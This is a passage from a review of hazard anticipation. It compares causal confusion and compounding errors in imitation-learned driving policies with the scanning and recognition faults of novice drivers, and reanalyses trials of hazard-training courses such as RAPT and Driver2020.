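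The paper also reproduces a driving result from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past positions. The policy with the record predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But its distance score was about half as high (145 against 269), and it needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3). It also had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though these counts varied too much to be convincing on their own.

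### Finding the right cue by intervening

As a remedy, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes finding out by experiment which features of the scene the policy should use. For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each screen into 30 numbers. Any subset of those numbers could be the true causes of the expert's actions, so there were $2^{30}$ possibilities, or about a billion.

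Training a billion policies isn't feasible, so the researchers trained one network that could act as any of them. At each training step, they hid a random subset of the features and gave the network a list of the visible ones. They then ran it in the game with one subset at a time and recorded each score. A simple linear model estimated how much each feature contributed to the score, and they used these estimates to favor better subsets in later trials. Alternatively, they could ask the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differed most across subsets.

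On the two control tasks, running the policies identified the correct causes within tens of trials. The Atari games took 1,000 trials each. As the table shows, this method recovered nearly all of the loss in Pong and about half in Enduro, and in UpNDown it scored higher than training on the compressed ordinary screen. In Pong, the chosen features covered the ball and the paddles but left out the number in the corner. Asking the expert didn't work for the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy plays.

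The researchers tested their remedy only in these simple settings, and it would be harder to use for hazard anticipation. Testing subsets means letting many bad policies drive, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The trials must also include the hazard. If no pedestrian ever steps out from behind the truck, a policy that ignores the truck scores as well as one that slows for it, or better if the score rewards speed.

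### The car that does not restart

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found causal confusion in a more realistic setting. They trained policies on a simulated expert's driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and gave the policies the camera image and the car's speed. Some cars stopped, for instance at a red light, and never moved again.

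In recorded driving, a car that is standing still at one moment is nearly always standing still at the next. The policy can therefore predict the expert's actions well by learning to apply no throttle at zero speed. Once the car stops, the policy applies no throttle and the car stays still. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem, and counted it whenever a car made no attempt to move for at least the last eight seconds before its time ran out.

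The share of drives that failed in this way rose as the training set grew from 2 to 100 hours, and most of the best overall results came from only 10 hours of data. The extra hours added many more ordinary moments but not enough variety.

Codevilla and colleagues then trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well, which made it more likely to learn visual signs of whether the car should be moving. In an unfamiliar town, this raised the share of successful drives from 66% to 90% with no traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, where some cars still got stuck.

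Two policies with the same architecture and training data developed different faults because their random seeds differed. One rear-ended other cars more often, and the other tended to stop when there was no threat.

These results date from 2019 and come from networks that were small by current standards. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) considerably reduced the inertia problem by explicitly training a policy to predict when to stop and go, although a few cars still got stuck at traffic lights. Other traffic helped, because a stationary car could start again in response to nearby vehicles moving. This is useful in a queue, but it is also another case of the agent relying on cues from other drivers.

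### How the two failures combine

Causal confusion does little harm while the policy stays on the expert's path, because the wrong cue and the right one lead to the same action there. Once compounding errors take the policy off that path, the wrong cue can keep it from returning, since the cue often depends on what the policy has just done.

The truck scene shows how this could happen with speed. Suppose that cautious drivers in the recordings slowed well before the truck, and that those still doing 50 km/h beside it had their foot on the accelerator. High speed next to a truck is then correlated with pressing the accelerator. A policy that slows slightly late reaches the truck at high speed, and that speed leads it to keep going, even though a pedestrian could be in the way. This is the inertia problem in reverse, and it begins with a small timing error that a policy with the right cues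 might have corrected a moment later.

More recordings of the same kind may make random errors rarer, but they can also strengthen the policy's reliance on the wrong cue, as Codevilla and colleagues found. Removing that cue still doesn't teach the policy how to recover from a position the expert was never in.

Causal confusion can also cause errors when the policy's own actions did not cause the distribution shift. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, distinguish shifts caused by the learner from external ones, such as a new camera or different weather. They consider experts who act on something that the recordings capture only through noisy measurements. For example, a driver on a slippery road responds to the grip of the tyres, but the data contain only rough signs of it, such as wheel slip. If the relation between the grip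 and those signs changes after training, a cloned policy can make systematic errors that no amount of additional data removes. Their experiments used partly simulated hospital records, so the size of the effect in driving is still unknown.

### What current driving models rely on

Causal confusion persists in larger models. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained vision-language models on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large dataset of real driving. The full version received camera images and a text description of the car's current motion, past positions and route, and it learned to write out its reasoning before planning a path. Another version received only the text and produced only the path, yet it planned as well as the full version or better. Removing the motion and route information caused a large drop in planning scores.

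A car's speed and route largely determine what it will do over the next few seconds, so it's reasonable for a model to use them. In ordinary traffic, a model may need little else. But speed and route contain no information about a truck beside a crosswalk, and a benchmark made up mostly of ordinary traffic will hardly penalise a model for missing the truck. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) still describes this kind of shortcut as an open challenge. It adds that the gains from using language models for driving might come from better causal reasoning or from new shortcuts through language, and that standard driving scores can't distinguish between the two.

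In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether SparseDrive, a planner trained by imitation that detects the road users around the car and then plans a path, relies on the wrong cues. They removed one detected object at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. They compared this with a physical estimate of whether the object was relevant, based mainly on whether it was in the car's path and how soon the two might collide. On average, relevant objects had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones. In individual frames, though, the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one did.

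This audit could misclassify caution about latent hazards. Its physical estimate is close to zero for a stationary object outside the car's path, such as a truck parked clear of the lane, so a policy that slowed because the truck might hide a pedestrian would appear to rely on a spurious cue. Guo and colleagues also tested a repair that makes the planner ignore such objects while driving, which could therefore remove the caution that hazard training is meant to produce.

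### Why a low error on held-out recordings reveals neither failure

Developers usually test a cloned policy on recordings held out of training. This catches a policy that has only memorised its examples. But the same kind of expert drove in these recordings, so they contain only situations that such experts get into. The score therefore doesn't measure how the policy behaves half a metre off the expert's path. A policy that relies on the wrong cues can also still score well, because the brake light still comes on when the expert brakes. The policy that always repeats the previous action would pass with an error rate of 0.00083.

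Guo and colleagues suppressed the irrelevant objects that had been influencing SparseDrive. The planner then relied on different things, but its official open-loop scores changed by less than 0.1 m.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for seven driving models to compare the average distance between the planned and recorded paths with a closed-loop score from simulated driving. If a smaller distance reliably predicted a better score, the rank correlation between the two would be close to −1. The paper reports −0.36, but the seven pairs of numbers it lists give −0.14, and with so few models neither figure is distinguishable from zero. UniAD, the model with the smallest distance, had the second-worst driving score.

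Better open-loop scores exist. The NAVSIM benchmark checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight models, which makes it useful for screening. But the other road users in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does, and four seconds leave little time for errors to build up.

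A high open-loop error isn't conclusive either. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that these tests often penalise a policy for choosing a valid alternative to the expert's action. A policy that slows for the truck when the recorded driver didn't would lose points.

In closed-loop tests, the policy's errors affect what it faces next, so these tests can reveal both failures, but only if the rest of the test setup doesn't mask them. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that under the default controller of Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, the results can hide whether a model can correct its own drift or react to a sudden obstacle. Some models benefit from this much more than others.

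## Finding out what a learner is missing

A novice who overlooks the danger at the parked truck and one who notices it but accepts the risk may drive past in the same way yet need different training. A closed-loop test of a driving agent is just as ambiguous, because a collision shows that the agent failed but not why. It is therefore worth finding the fault before choosing a training method.

A novice may fail to look where a danger could arise, look there but not recognise the danger, recognise it but respond too late, or accept the risk. These four faults roughly match the steps in Vlakveld's definition of hazard anticipation, and one driver can have several.

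### What goes wrong in crashes

*Young novice drivers* (McKnight and McKnight, 2003) analysed written descriptions of more than 2,000 crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19. According to Thomas and colleagues, the main failures it found were inadequate scanning of the road (43.6%), poor attention (23.0%) and unsuitable speed (20.8%). *Long-Term Effects of Hazard Anticipation Training on Novice Drivers* (Taylor, Masserang and colleagues) gives 42.7% for scanning and adds that speeds above 70 mph accounted for only 1.5% of the crashes.

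Investigators who went to the scenes of serious crashes came to similar conclusions. *Prevalence of teen driver errors leading to serious motor vehicle crashes* (2011) covers 822 drivers aged 15 to 18. Of their errors, 46.3% were recognition errors, such as distraction or not looking properly, and 40.1% were decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Only 8.0% were performance errors, such as losing control of the car.

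So most of these crashes did not begin with reckless driving or clumsy handling. But the categories do not match the four faults. If a driver looks at the truck, does not recognize the hazard and hits a pedestrian, the crash will probably be recorded as a failure to search. "Too fast for the conditions" covers drivers who missed the danger as well as drivers who accepted it.

The percentages also do not show what novices do worse than other drivers. *Information, assessment, or decision* (Picco, Stuiver and colleagues, 2025) cites similar figures for drivers in general: 41% recognition errors, 33% decision errors and 11% performance errors. McKnight and McKnight found only a few small differences between first-year drivers and more experienced teenagers. Novices crash far more often, but apparently in much the same ways as everyone else. To find out what novices lack, researchers have to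 compare them directly with experienced drivers.

### Where novices look

Pradhan and colleagues also tracked drivers' eyes in scenes other than the one with the truck beside the crosswalk. In one, a truck waiting to turn left hid the oncoming lane from drivers going straight. 4.5% of the novices looked past its edge, compared with 20.0% of drivers aged 19 to 29 and 50.0% of those aged 60 to 75. Novices also looked less often at a pedestrian in plain view who was about to cross (42.9%, against 52.4% and 89.5%). The two younger groups did not differ significantly in either scene, but they did when the researchers combined all seven reported measures.

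The gap appears on real roads too. Taylor and colleagues had 15 experienced drivers and 13 novices drive the same 13-mile route. The novices had held a licence for about a month and had no hazard training. The experienced drivers looked where they should 81.6% of the time and the novices 47.3%. When the novices came back about eight months later, they scored 37.7%. The drop could easily be chance, but nothing suggests that eight months of driving had taught them to look in the right places. Since crash rates fall steeply over those months, new drivers are probably getting safer in other ways first.

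A learner can look at the right place and still take the wrong action. One of Pradhan's scenes had a sign warning of a stop ahead, with the stop sign half hidden around a bend. Going by the percentages, ten novices looked at the warning and four stopped at the line, so at least six looked at the warning but didn't stop at the line.

Pradhan and colleagues also suggested that novices may be able to predict such dangers, but not while they are busy controlling a car. They thought this unlikely, since the novices had already spent many hours driving. An instructor could check by testing the same person with a paused video and in a driving simulator. A novice who explains the truck scene correctly on video but never glances at the truck while driving needs practice more than explanation.

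### What happens after they look

In *The development of hazard perception*, Huestegge, Skottke and colleagues (2009) measured how long drivers took to find a hazard separately from how long they took to respond after first looking at it. They showed 20 experienced and 20 inexperienced drivers 90 photographs of traffic, each for two seconds, and asked them to press a key if they would brake or slow down. An eye tracker recorded when each person first looked at the hazard. Both groups looked at it about equally soon, but the inexperienced drivers took longer to press the key after that.

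This is compatible with the eye-tracking results from the simulator. In a photograph the hazard is already visible and there are few places to search, whereas a driver passing the truck has to look at a spot where nothing is happening. The experiment also does not show whether participants spent the extra time recognising the hazard or deciding to respond.

A test that stops the video avoids the problem of timing. In *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, Wu, Sun and Gu (2021) blacked out the screen just as a hazard began to develop and gave people up to 90 seconds to write down what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next. Novices averaged 3.44 points out of 6 and experienced drivers 4.65. The gap was widest for what would happen next (0.88 against 1.40 out of 2) and narrowest for where the hazard was (1.32 against 1.63). In other words,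 many novices could locate the hazard without knowing what it was about to do. The experienced drivers were also about ten years older. Experience was associated with 45% of the variation in scores, but only 9% after adjusting for age, sex and education.

*Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers' Visual and Driving Behaviors* found that novices braked as soon as experienced drivers did in near-collisions without a warning system. They pressed the pedal harder, though, and tended to come closer to a collision, possibly because they braked less smoothly. Since novices do not seem to be slow once an emergency is under way, their late responses to developing hazards probably come mostly from the time they take to work out what is going on.

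### Discrimination and the threshold for responding

Many hazard perception tests measure how quickly people press a button. A driver who sees the hazard but considers it too ordinary to mention will press late or never, and will get the same score as one who did not notice it. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence, can separate the two. It needs harmless scenes as well as hazardous ones. If $H$ is the share of hazardous scenes that a driver calls hazardous, and $F$ is the share of harmless scenes that the driver also calls hazardous, then the driver's discrimination is

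$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1). A driver who can't tell the scenes apart has a $d'$ of 0. The threshold is how much evidence of danger the driver needs before saying yes. Raising it lowers both $H$ and $F$ and leaves $d'$ unchanged.

Wallis and Horswill (2007), in *Using fuzzy signal detection theory to determine why experienced and trained drivers*, asked whether novices respond more slowly because they are worse at telling more hazardous scenes from less hazardous ones, or because they have a higher threshold for responding. They argued that traffic scenes do not divide neatly into hazardous and harmless, so they scored drivers' responses against experts' ratings of how hazardous each scene was. If experts rate a scene 60% hazardous and a driver's response amounts to 80%, the driver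 gets 0.6 of a hit and 0.2 of a false alarm. Novices discriminated as well as experienced drivers, but untrained novices had a higher threshold in the button-pressing test. This difference disappeared when people simply rated the scenes.

Ventsislavova, Gugliotta and colleagues found the opposite in *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road*. They cut each video just before the critical moment and asked whether there was a hazard. A clip counted as hazardous if the driver of the filming car had to brake or swerve. "Offenders" were drivers on a compulsory course after losing their licences. The last column below is calculated from the percentages.

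| Group | Hazardous clips called hazardous | Harmless clips called hazardous | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, no offences | 86% | 19% | 1.96 |
| Experienced offenders | 73% | 40% | 0.87 |
| Novices, no offences | 64% | 47% | 0.43 |
| Novice offenders | 56% | 52% | 0.10 |

The novices without offences had a hit rate of 64% and false alarms in 47% of harmless clips. If they had discriminated as well as the experienced drivers and only been more reluctant to say yes, they would have had false alarms in about 5% of harmless clips at that hit rate. The groups' thresholds for saying yes did not differ significantly.

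The two studies set different tasks, and both have weaknesses. Wallis and Horswill's results depend on the experts' ratings. The final version of the Spanish test had only five harmless clips, and its "novices" had held a licence for up to eight years. *Effects of Driving Experience and Hazard Types on Hazard Detection* (2019) partly supports both studies. Its 35 experienced drivers discriminated better than its 35 novices, but the statistical analysis attributed slow responses to strict thresholds. Experience probably improves discrimination and makes people readier to respond. A course could therefore speed up button presses just by making people readier to press, so a test of training has to count false alarms.

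Harmless scenes also need to be chosen carefully when testing for latent hazards. If the filming car drove past the truck without slowing and nobody stepped out, the clip would count as harmless under the Spanish definition, and a driver who called it hazardous would lose marks for anticipating. It would be better to classify a scene by what could be hidden in it.

A driver may have a high threshold because they don't realize how dangerous the situation is, rather than because they like risk. Sun and Hua (2019), in *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, let people watch each clip again before rating the danger, and novices still gave lower ratings than experienced drivers. Experienced drivers who rated partly hidden hazards as more dangerous also responded to them faster (a correlation of −0.36). Novices showed no such link (0.10), so persuading them that a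 scene is dangerous may not be enough to make them act sooner.

The best sign of real risk acceptance in these studies comes from the Spanish offenders. They were worse at saying whether there was a hazard, but not significantly worse at the follow-up questions about what it was, where it was and what would happen next. Ventsislavova and colleagues suggest that offenders may answer impulsively and recognize the danger only when prompted to think about it. Offenders also chose to brake or swerve slightly less often. But most novices are not offenders, and the crash figures suggest that deliberate recklessness explains only a small part of their problem. The few who do seek thrills crashed more in the Virginia recordings, and a course on where to look may well be the wrong treatment for them.

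Picco and colleagues tried to locate a driver's fault more directly, by supplying one step of the driver's reasoning and seeing whether the driving improved. Their simulator displayed either the driver's speed and distance from the car ahead, a thumbs up or down, or an instruction such as "slow down". If the speed and distance alone help, the driver was missing information. If only the instruction helps, the driver had the information but did not see the need to change. If nothing helps, the problem may be motivation. The instruction worked best, but the effects were limited, and the 29 people who completed the study were ordinary drivers. An instructor could do the same at the truck by first pointing to its front edge, then mentioning that someone may be behind it, and finally telling the learner to slow down.

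### Checks for an agent

Engineers can run an agent through the same scene a thousand times with a single change, which they can't do with a person. Four checks are useful, and most reuse methods from research on causal confusion.

An engineer can compare open-loop and closed-loop results at the hazard itself, since an average over the whole drive will hide a few seconds beside a truck. Suppose a policy accurately predicts the expert's slowing on recordings but does not slow when it drives there itself. It may have drifted into a position that the recordings do not cover, or it may predict slowing only because the car is already slowing. To tell which, the engineer can place the car on the expert's path, at the expert's speed, just before the expert began to brake. If the policy now slows, the problem was drift, but if it still does not, it has not learned to start slowing in response to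 the scene.

Another check is to remove the car's speed and past motion from the policy's inputs, as Song and colleagues did with their driving models. Retraining without these inputs shows whether a policy can drive without them. Blanking them out tests the existing policy, but also gives it input unlike anything in its training, so a bad result may only reflect the unfamiliar input.

Removing objects from an agent's input is the closest equivalent to tracking a human driver's eyes. If the planned speed is the same with and without a parked truck, the truck had no influence on it. Guo and colleagues tested a planner this way, but they estimated an object's relevance from how likely it was to be hit, so a truck parked clear of the lane counts as irrelevant. For latent hazards, an engineer should compare the agent's response to a truck that hides a crosswalk with its response to one parked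 against a barrier that nobody could cross. The same $d'$ then measures how well the agent distinguishes the two. A policy that slows for 80 out of 100 trucks hiding a crosswalk and 10 out of 100 parked against a barrier has a $d'$ of 2.1. One that slows for 95 and 80 has a $d'$ of 0.8, even though it would probably hit fewer pedestrians. Luo and colleagues got something like the 0.8 policy when they trained without the pedestrian-free versions of their scenes.

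Engineers can also compare how often dangerous situations occur in the training data and in the policy's own driving. A common measure is time to collision, the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. If such moments make up 1 in 20,000 of the training examples and 1 in 1,000 of the policy's own, the policy gets into them 20 times as often as its expert did, with very few examples of how to get out. But time to collision can't be calculated without another road user, as at an empty crosswalk behind a truck, however fast the car is going. Engineers therefore have to count those scenes separately and record the car's speed in each.

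### How closely the faults match

The table lists each human fault with its nearest equivalent in an agent, then two other comparisons relevant to the choice of training.

| In a new driver | Nearest equivalent in an agent | Check for the agent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look at the truck's edge | The truck is in the image but has no effect on the action | Remove the truck from the scene | Weak |
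| Looks but does not recognise the danger | Reacts in the same way to any parked truck | Compare trucks that hide a crosswalk with trucks that hide nothing | Good |
| Recognises the danger but responds late | Starts to slow too close to the truck | Compare where the policy and the expert begin to slow | Partial |
| Accepts the risk | Copies drivers who did not slow | Count how many recorded drivers slowed | Weak |
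| Has had few near-collisions in supervised practice | Has few near-collisions in its expert's recordings | Compare times to collision in training and in use | Good, with one exception |
| No clear equivalent | Repeats its own previous action | Retrain without speed and past motion | None |

A novice driver's failure to look is only a weak match for the policy's failure, because the causes differ. The novice has no information about the truck's edge, usually because it never occurred to them that there was anything to see, so telling them where to look supplies what was missing. The policy receives the whole image at every moment but doesn't use the information about the truck, because something else, such as its own speed, predicts the expert's actions well enough. A wider or sharper camera view doesn't remove that false cue, and extra inputs can add new ones.

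Late responses by people and policies look alike but may have different causes. A person may respond late because recognising a hazard takes time. A policy does a fixed amount of computation before each action, so when it responds late, the cause is more likely to be the data, for instance experts who braked late, or a car that is already moving faster than the expert's was.

The comparison between supervised practice and expert data is stronger. Both contain few near-collisions, partly because of the skill of someone other than the learner. But learner drivers make their own mistakes in practice and are told about them. *HazAPP* cites research suggesting that parents tend to give instructions about handling the car after an error, which is late for avoiding a hazard but still corrects the learner. An expert's recordings contain neither the policy's errors nor any feedback on them.

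An agent trained only to copy does not seek thrills. If it takes risks at the truck, probably either the people it copied did too or the training penalty gave those moments too little weight. An engineer can change both the demonstrations and the penalty directly. Agents can also crash in simulation without harming anyone. Unlike the drivers in Pradhan's simulator, a policy that has stopped training and keeps no memory between runs cannot learn from one run to expect a pedestrian in the next. An engineer can therefore send the pedestrian out on every run, at a slightly different moment each time, to find exactly how late the pedestrian can step out before the agent can no longer avoid a collision.

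## Whether hazard training reduces crashes

Hazard training reliably raises new drivers' scores on hazard tests, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces their crashes overall. NHTSA describes a 2015 review by McDonald and colleagues in which trained drivers under 21 improved in all 19 studies, but none of the studies counted crashes. Kuipers and colleagues cite reviews from 2023 and 2024 that also report gains immediately after training. Two large trials, one in California and one in Britain, counted crashes. Neither found a clear overall effect, but neither was large enough to rule out a useful one.

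### Eight minutes of training in California

Thomas and colleagues tested RAPT, the short computer course that teaches new drivers where to look for hidden dangers, at six Californian licensing offices in 2011. They recruited 5,251 people aged 16 to 18 who had passed their driving test that day, and paid each of them $30. Each office alternated weekly between giving participants the whole course and giving them only its opening test. The researchers then used state records to count each driver's crashes over the next 12 months.

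Alternating by week is not true randomisation, but new drivers had no obvious way to pick a training week. The two groups were similar in age, sex and the crash rates of their home areas. About 78% of the people staff approached took part.

The course showed trainees nine scenes and asked them to click where they would look. They found 1.98 of the nine hazards on average before training and 6.77 afterwards. The training took about eight minutes. But the final test used the same nine scenes as the training, so a trainee could do well by remembering where to click. The untrained group did not take the final test, so some of the gain may also have come from seeing the scenes twice.

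Over the next year, trained drivers had 0.082 crashes each and untrained drivers 0.089. That is 8% fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 439 crashes in total, the result is compatible with anything from about 24% fewer crashes to 11% more. For a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, training would have to prevent about a quarter of crashes, which is a lot to expect from eight minutes of computer training. The researchers also found no effect on the time until a driver's first crash or on traffic violations.

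### The result for young men

The trial is better known for its separate results for men and women. Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). Trained women had 10.7% more crashes than untrained women, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.457). The table gives crashes per driver in the first year.

| Group | Untrained | Trained |
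|---|---|---|
| Men, 16 | 0.080 | 0.096 |
| Men, 17 | 0.129 | 0.074 |
| Men, 18 | 0.116 | 0.075 |
| Women, 16 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Women, 17 | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| Women, 18 | 0.083 | 0.100 |

There are some reasons to take this difference between men and women seriously. The researchers had planned the comparison, so they did not find the difference by searching through subgroups. They also suggest two reasons why men might benefit more. Young men drive more miles and admit to more speeding, so they may have more crashes to avoid, and other research suggests that men gain more from computer-based training.

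The second explanation does not fit the trial's data. Men improved by 4.80 hazards and women by 4.79, so if RAPT helped only men, it wasn't because they learned more of what it taught. Earlier research on hazard training had also found no difference between the sexes.

The statistics are also fragile. The subgroup result depends on whether the effect of training really differs between men and women, and the evidence for that was borderline (p = 0.047). The researchers tried five statistical models, three of which allowed the effect to differ by sex, with p-values for the difference between 0.032 and 0.058. The researchers chose their final model partly because it showed a significant difference. The crash counts in the report's appendix are slightly lower than its analysis implies. With those counts (139 crashes among untrained men and 107 among trained men), the p-value for men rises from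 0.019 to about 0.05. The researchers assigned whole weeks of drivers together, but the analysis appears to treat every driver as independent, which can make p-values too small.

The results don't follow a sensible pattern by age. Among 16-year-old men, the trained group crashed more often. Among untrained 17-year-olds, the men had the highest crash rate in the table and the women had the lowest, which can happen by chance when each cell contains only a few dozen crashes.

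The result for men is worth testing again, but it is weak evidence that RAPT prevents a quarter of young men's crashes. The same analysis suggests that RAPT makes young women less safe, so anyone who accepts the result for men should also worry about that. The overall estimate of 8% is probably a better guide for both sexes, though the true effect may be zero.

### A British offer that few people took up

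*Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024) summarises a much larger British trial, which recruited 28,521 people aged 17 to 24. It randomly assigned each person either to a control group or to be offered one of five interventions. The interventions for learner drivers were hazard training, a logbook app to encourage practice, and a class on driving safely. Those for people who had just passed their test were an app that scored their driving and materials for agreeing limits on risky driving with a parent or other mentor.

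None of the five had a detectable effect on the collisions that drivers reported in their first year. But few people used what they were offered. The researchers counted anyone who recorded one journey or completed one module as a user, yet only 3% used the logbook, 4% the mentoring materials, 5% the class, 11% the hazard training and 16% the driving app. In interviews, learners said they mainly wanted to pass their test, and they were more interested in material that would help with that.

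Such low uptake would hide almost any benefit of hazard training. If the training prevents 20% of collisions among the people who do it, but only 10% of those offered it do so, the whole group has only 2% fewer collisions than the control group, because the other 90% drive as they would have anyway.

To see how large a trial would have to be to detect this, take a 0.19 chance of having a collision in the first year. That is close to the trial's own estimate for a man aged 17 to 21 who drives 2,500 miles. A 2% reduction brings it down to 0.1862. The number of drivers needed in each group is roughly

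$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is the chance of a collision without the offer and $p_2$ the chance with it. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With these numbers, $n$ is about 166,000. The table shows how this depends on take-up, if the training always prevents 20% of collisions among those who do it.

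| Share who do the training | Reduction across the whole group | Drivers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1,500 |
| 50% | 10% | 6,400 |
| 10% | 2% | 166,000 |

Driver2020 had collision data for 803 people offered hazard training and 948 in the control group. The sample would have been rather small even if everyone offered the training had done it. This was partly because test centres closed during the pandemic, and many learners could not take their test in time to contribute data.

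The hazard training group reported 0.041 collisions per 1,000 miles and the control group 0.045, a difference of 9%. A rough calculation from these rates gives a range from about 25% fewer collisions to 10% more, nearly the same as in California. If only 11% of the training group had done any training, though, a real 9% reduction would mean that training prevented about 80% of those drivers' collisions. That isn't plausible, so most of the difference would have to be due to chance.

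The 11% may be too low for this purpose, because it appears to be a share of everyone offered the training (412 of roughly 3,700), including people who never passed their test or stopped answering surveys. People who stayed in the trial were probably keener, so the share among the 803 could have been much higher, though no more than about half. Even if it was half, the trial was far too small to detect a 20% benefit.

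Helman and Weekley also compared the people who did at least one hazard module with similar people in the control group. The trained people said they broke the speed limit less often in their first three months (11.4 against 14.3 on a scale from 0 to 100). They also needed fewer attempts at the theory test (1.19 against 1.37), which in Britain includes a hazard perception test. This comparison is not randomised, and people who volunteer for extra safety training may already be more careful or studious. The researchers had planned to use scores from the hazard perception test, but the government agency that runs it could not supply them, so the trial has no direct measure of whether the training improved hazard perception.

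The trial is good evidence that offering new drivers an optional course will do little for road safety, but it provides very little evidence about what would happen if every learner had to take one.

### A Dutch course that helped until the driving test

Kuipers and colleagues studied 2,372 Dutch students who learned to drive partly on simulators between 2008 and 2023. Some of the simulators offered about four hours of hazard training, including scenarios designed to make the student crash, followed by an explanation and another try. The comparison group used simulators without this training. Few students had a choice about the training, because it depended on which simulator their driving school had.

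Students who had hazard training did better while they were learning to drive. They had 39.2 hours of on-road lessons, compared with 43.3 for the others, and 64% passed the driving exam at the first attempt, compared with 52%. The differences disappeared after they got their licences. In the first year, 10% of the trained drivers and 9% of the others reported an accident, and the two groups reported about the same number of violations and errors.

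Kuipers and colleagues conclude that hazard awareness is trainable but that emotion and motivation limit its benefits once people drive alone. This may be right, but the accident figures are weak evidence either way. Although the cohort is large, the first-year comparison includes only 124 trained drivers and 462 others. By a rough calculation, the trained drivers' true accident rate could be anywhere from 40% lower than the others' to twice as high. Drivers also reported their own accidents, sometimes years later.

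The better results under supervision have problems too. The hazard scenarios only became available in 2013, but some of the comparison group had trained as early as 2008, so changes in teaching or in the exam over those years could have contributed to the results. The driving schools with newer simulators may also have been better schools. The lead author works for Green Dino, which makes the simulators, and sits on its board. The company also supplied the data and helped pay for the study. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the favourable results, but less so about the lack of a benefit after licensing, because that finding is unlikely to help sales.

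Getting a licence sooner could even make drivers less safe. Across the cohort, drivers who had spent fewer hours driving with an instructor reported slightly more violations in their first year (a correlation of −0.11). If a course makes students ready for the exam four hours sooner, they lose four hours of supervised driving, so a fair test of the course would keep those hours the same in both groups.

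### Changes in everyday driving

A longer course with spaced practice has produced more encouraging results. It runs online for six weeks and uses more than a hundred video clips of real crashes. In a randomised trial, half of a group of novice drivers took the course. All of them had dashcams and GPS trackers in their own cars for a month before the course and two months after it. The drivers who took it braked hard less often, sped less and over-revved their engines less.

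These changes occurred in ordinary driving, so they are more convincing than a higher score on a screen-based test. But they are only surrogates for crashes. Drivers who anticipate hazards should brake hard less often, and so should drivers who have just become gentler with the pedals. The drop in over-revving suggests that some drivers had become gentler, because engine speed has little to do with noticing hazards. The drivers also knew that they had taken a safety course and that a camera was recording them. Gentler driving may well prevent crashes, but it isn't the benefit the course was designed to produce.

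Heavy braking also fails to measure some of what a hazard course teaches. When nobody is hidden behind a parked truck, a driver who passes it at full speed does not brake, and a driver who slows for it does not brake heavily, so the dashcam records neither. Their records can differ only on the rare occasions when someone steps out.

In *Further down the road*, Horswill, Hill and colleagues tested whether the skill lasts, since earlier research had found that the benefits of hazard training often fade and sometimes vanish. They randomly assigned novices to take the course or go without, then tested how well both groups predicted what would happen next in traffic. Trained drivers did substantially better both about nine days and about ten weeks after the course, with no significant decline. The course did not make them more confident, which matters because drivers who feel more skilled may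 take more risks.

Ten weeks covers a good part of the period when new drivers' crash rates fall fastest, so a skill that lasts that long could be useful even if it fades later. Nobody has yet followed people who took this course for long enough, or in large enough numbers, to count their crashes.

### Trials still under way

Two American trials should improve the evidence. The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health's *Washington State Driving Intervention Research Study* planned to include 8,000 people taking lessons with one driving school. It randomly assigns each of the driving school's locations to hazard training, training in keeping attention on the road, videos about car maintenance, or the usual course. The hazard training takes about an hour.

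Crashes are a main outcome of this trial, which counts them for up to 12 months after licensing using state records and a phone app. According to Syfrah (2023), a website that copies trial records, the trial had stopped recruiting by March 2026. The researchers expected to finish collecting the main data at the end of July 2026 and to complete the study in February 2027.

Since the training is part of a course people already take, take-up should be much higher than in Britain. But the 8,000 people are split into four groups of about 2,000, which are smaller than the groups in California. At the Californian crash rate, a comparison of two groups would probably miss any reduction smaller than about 28%. Assigning whole locations to groups makes the trial even less sensitive, because learners at the same location tend to have similar instructors and roads. Another unclear result is quite possible,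 and it would not mean the training had failed.

*A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training for reducing crash* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial in Pennsylvania of about 1,000 learners aged 16 and 17. One group gets six hours of lessons with an instructor, another gets a two-hour online course called ACCEL, which includes material from RAPT, and a control group gets an online course on subjects such as car maintenance and seat belts. Recruitment began in August 2024, and the researchers expect to finish in December 2027.

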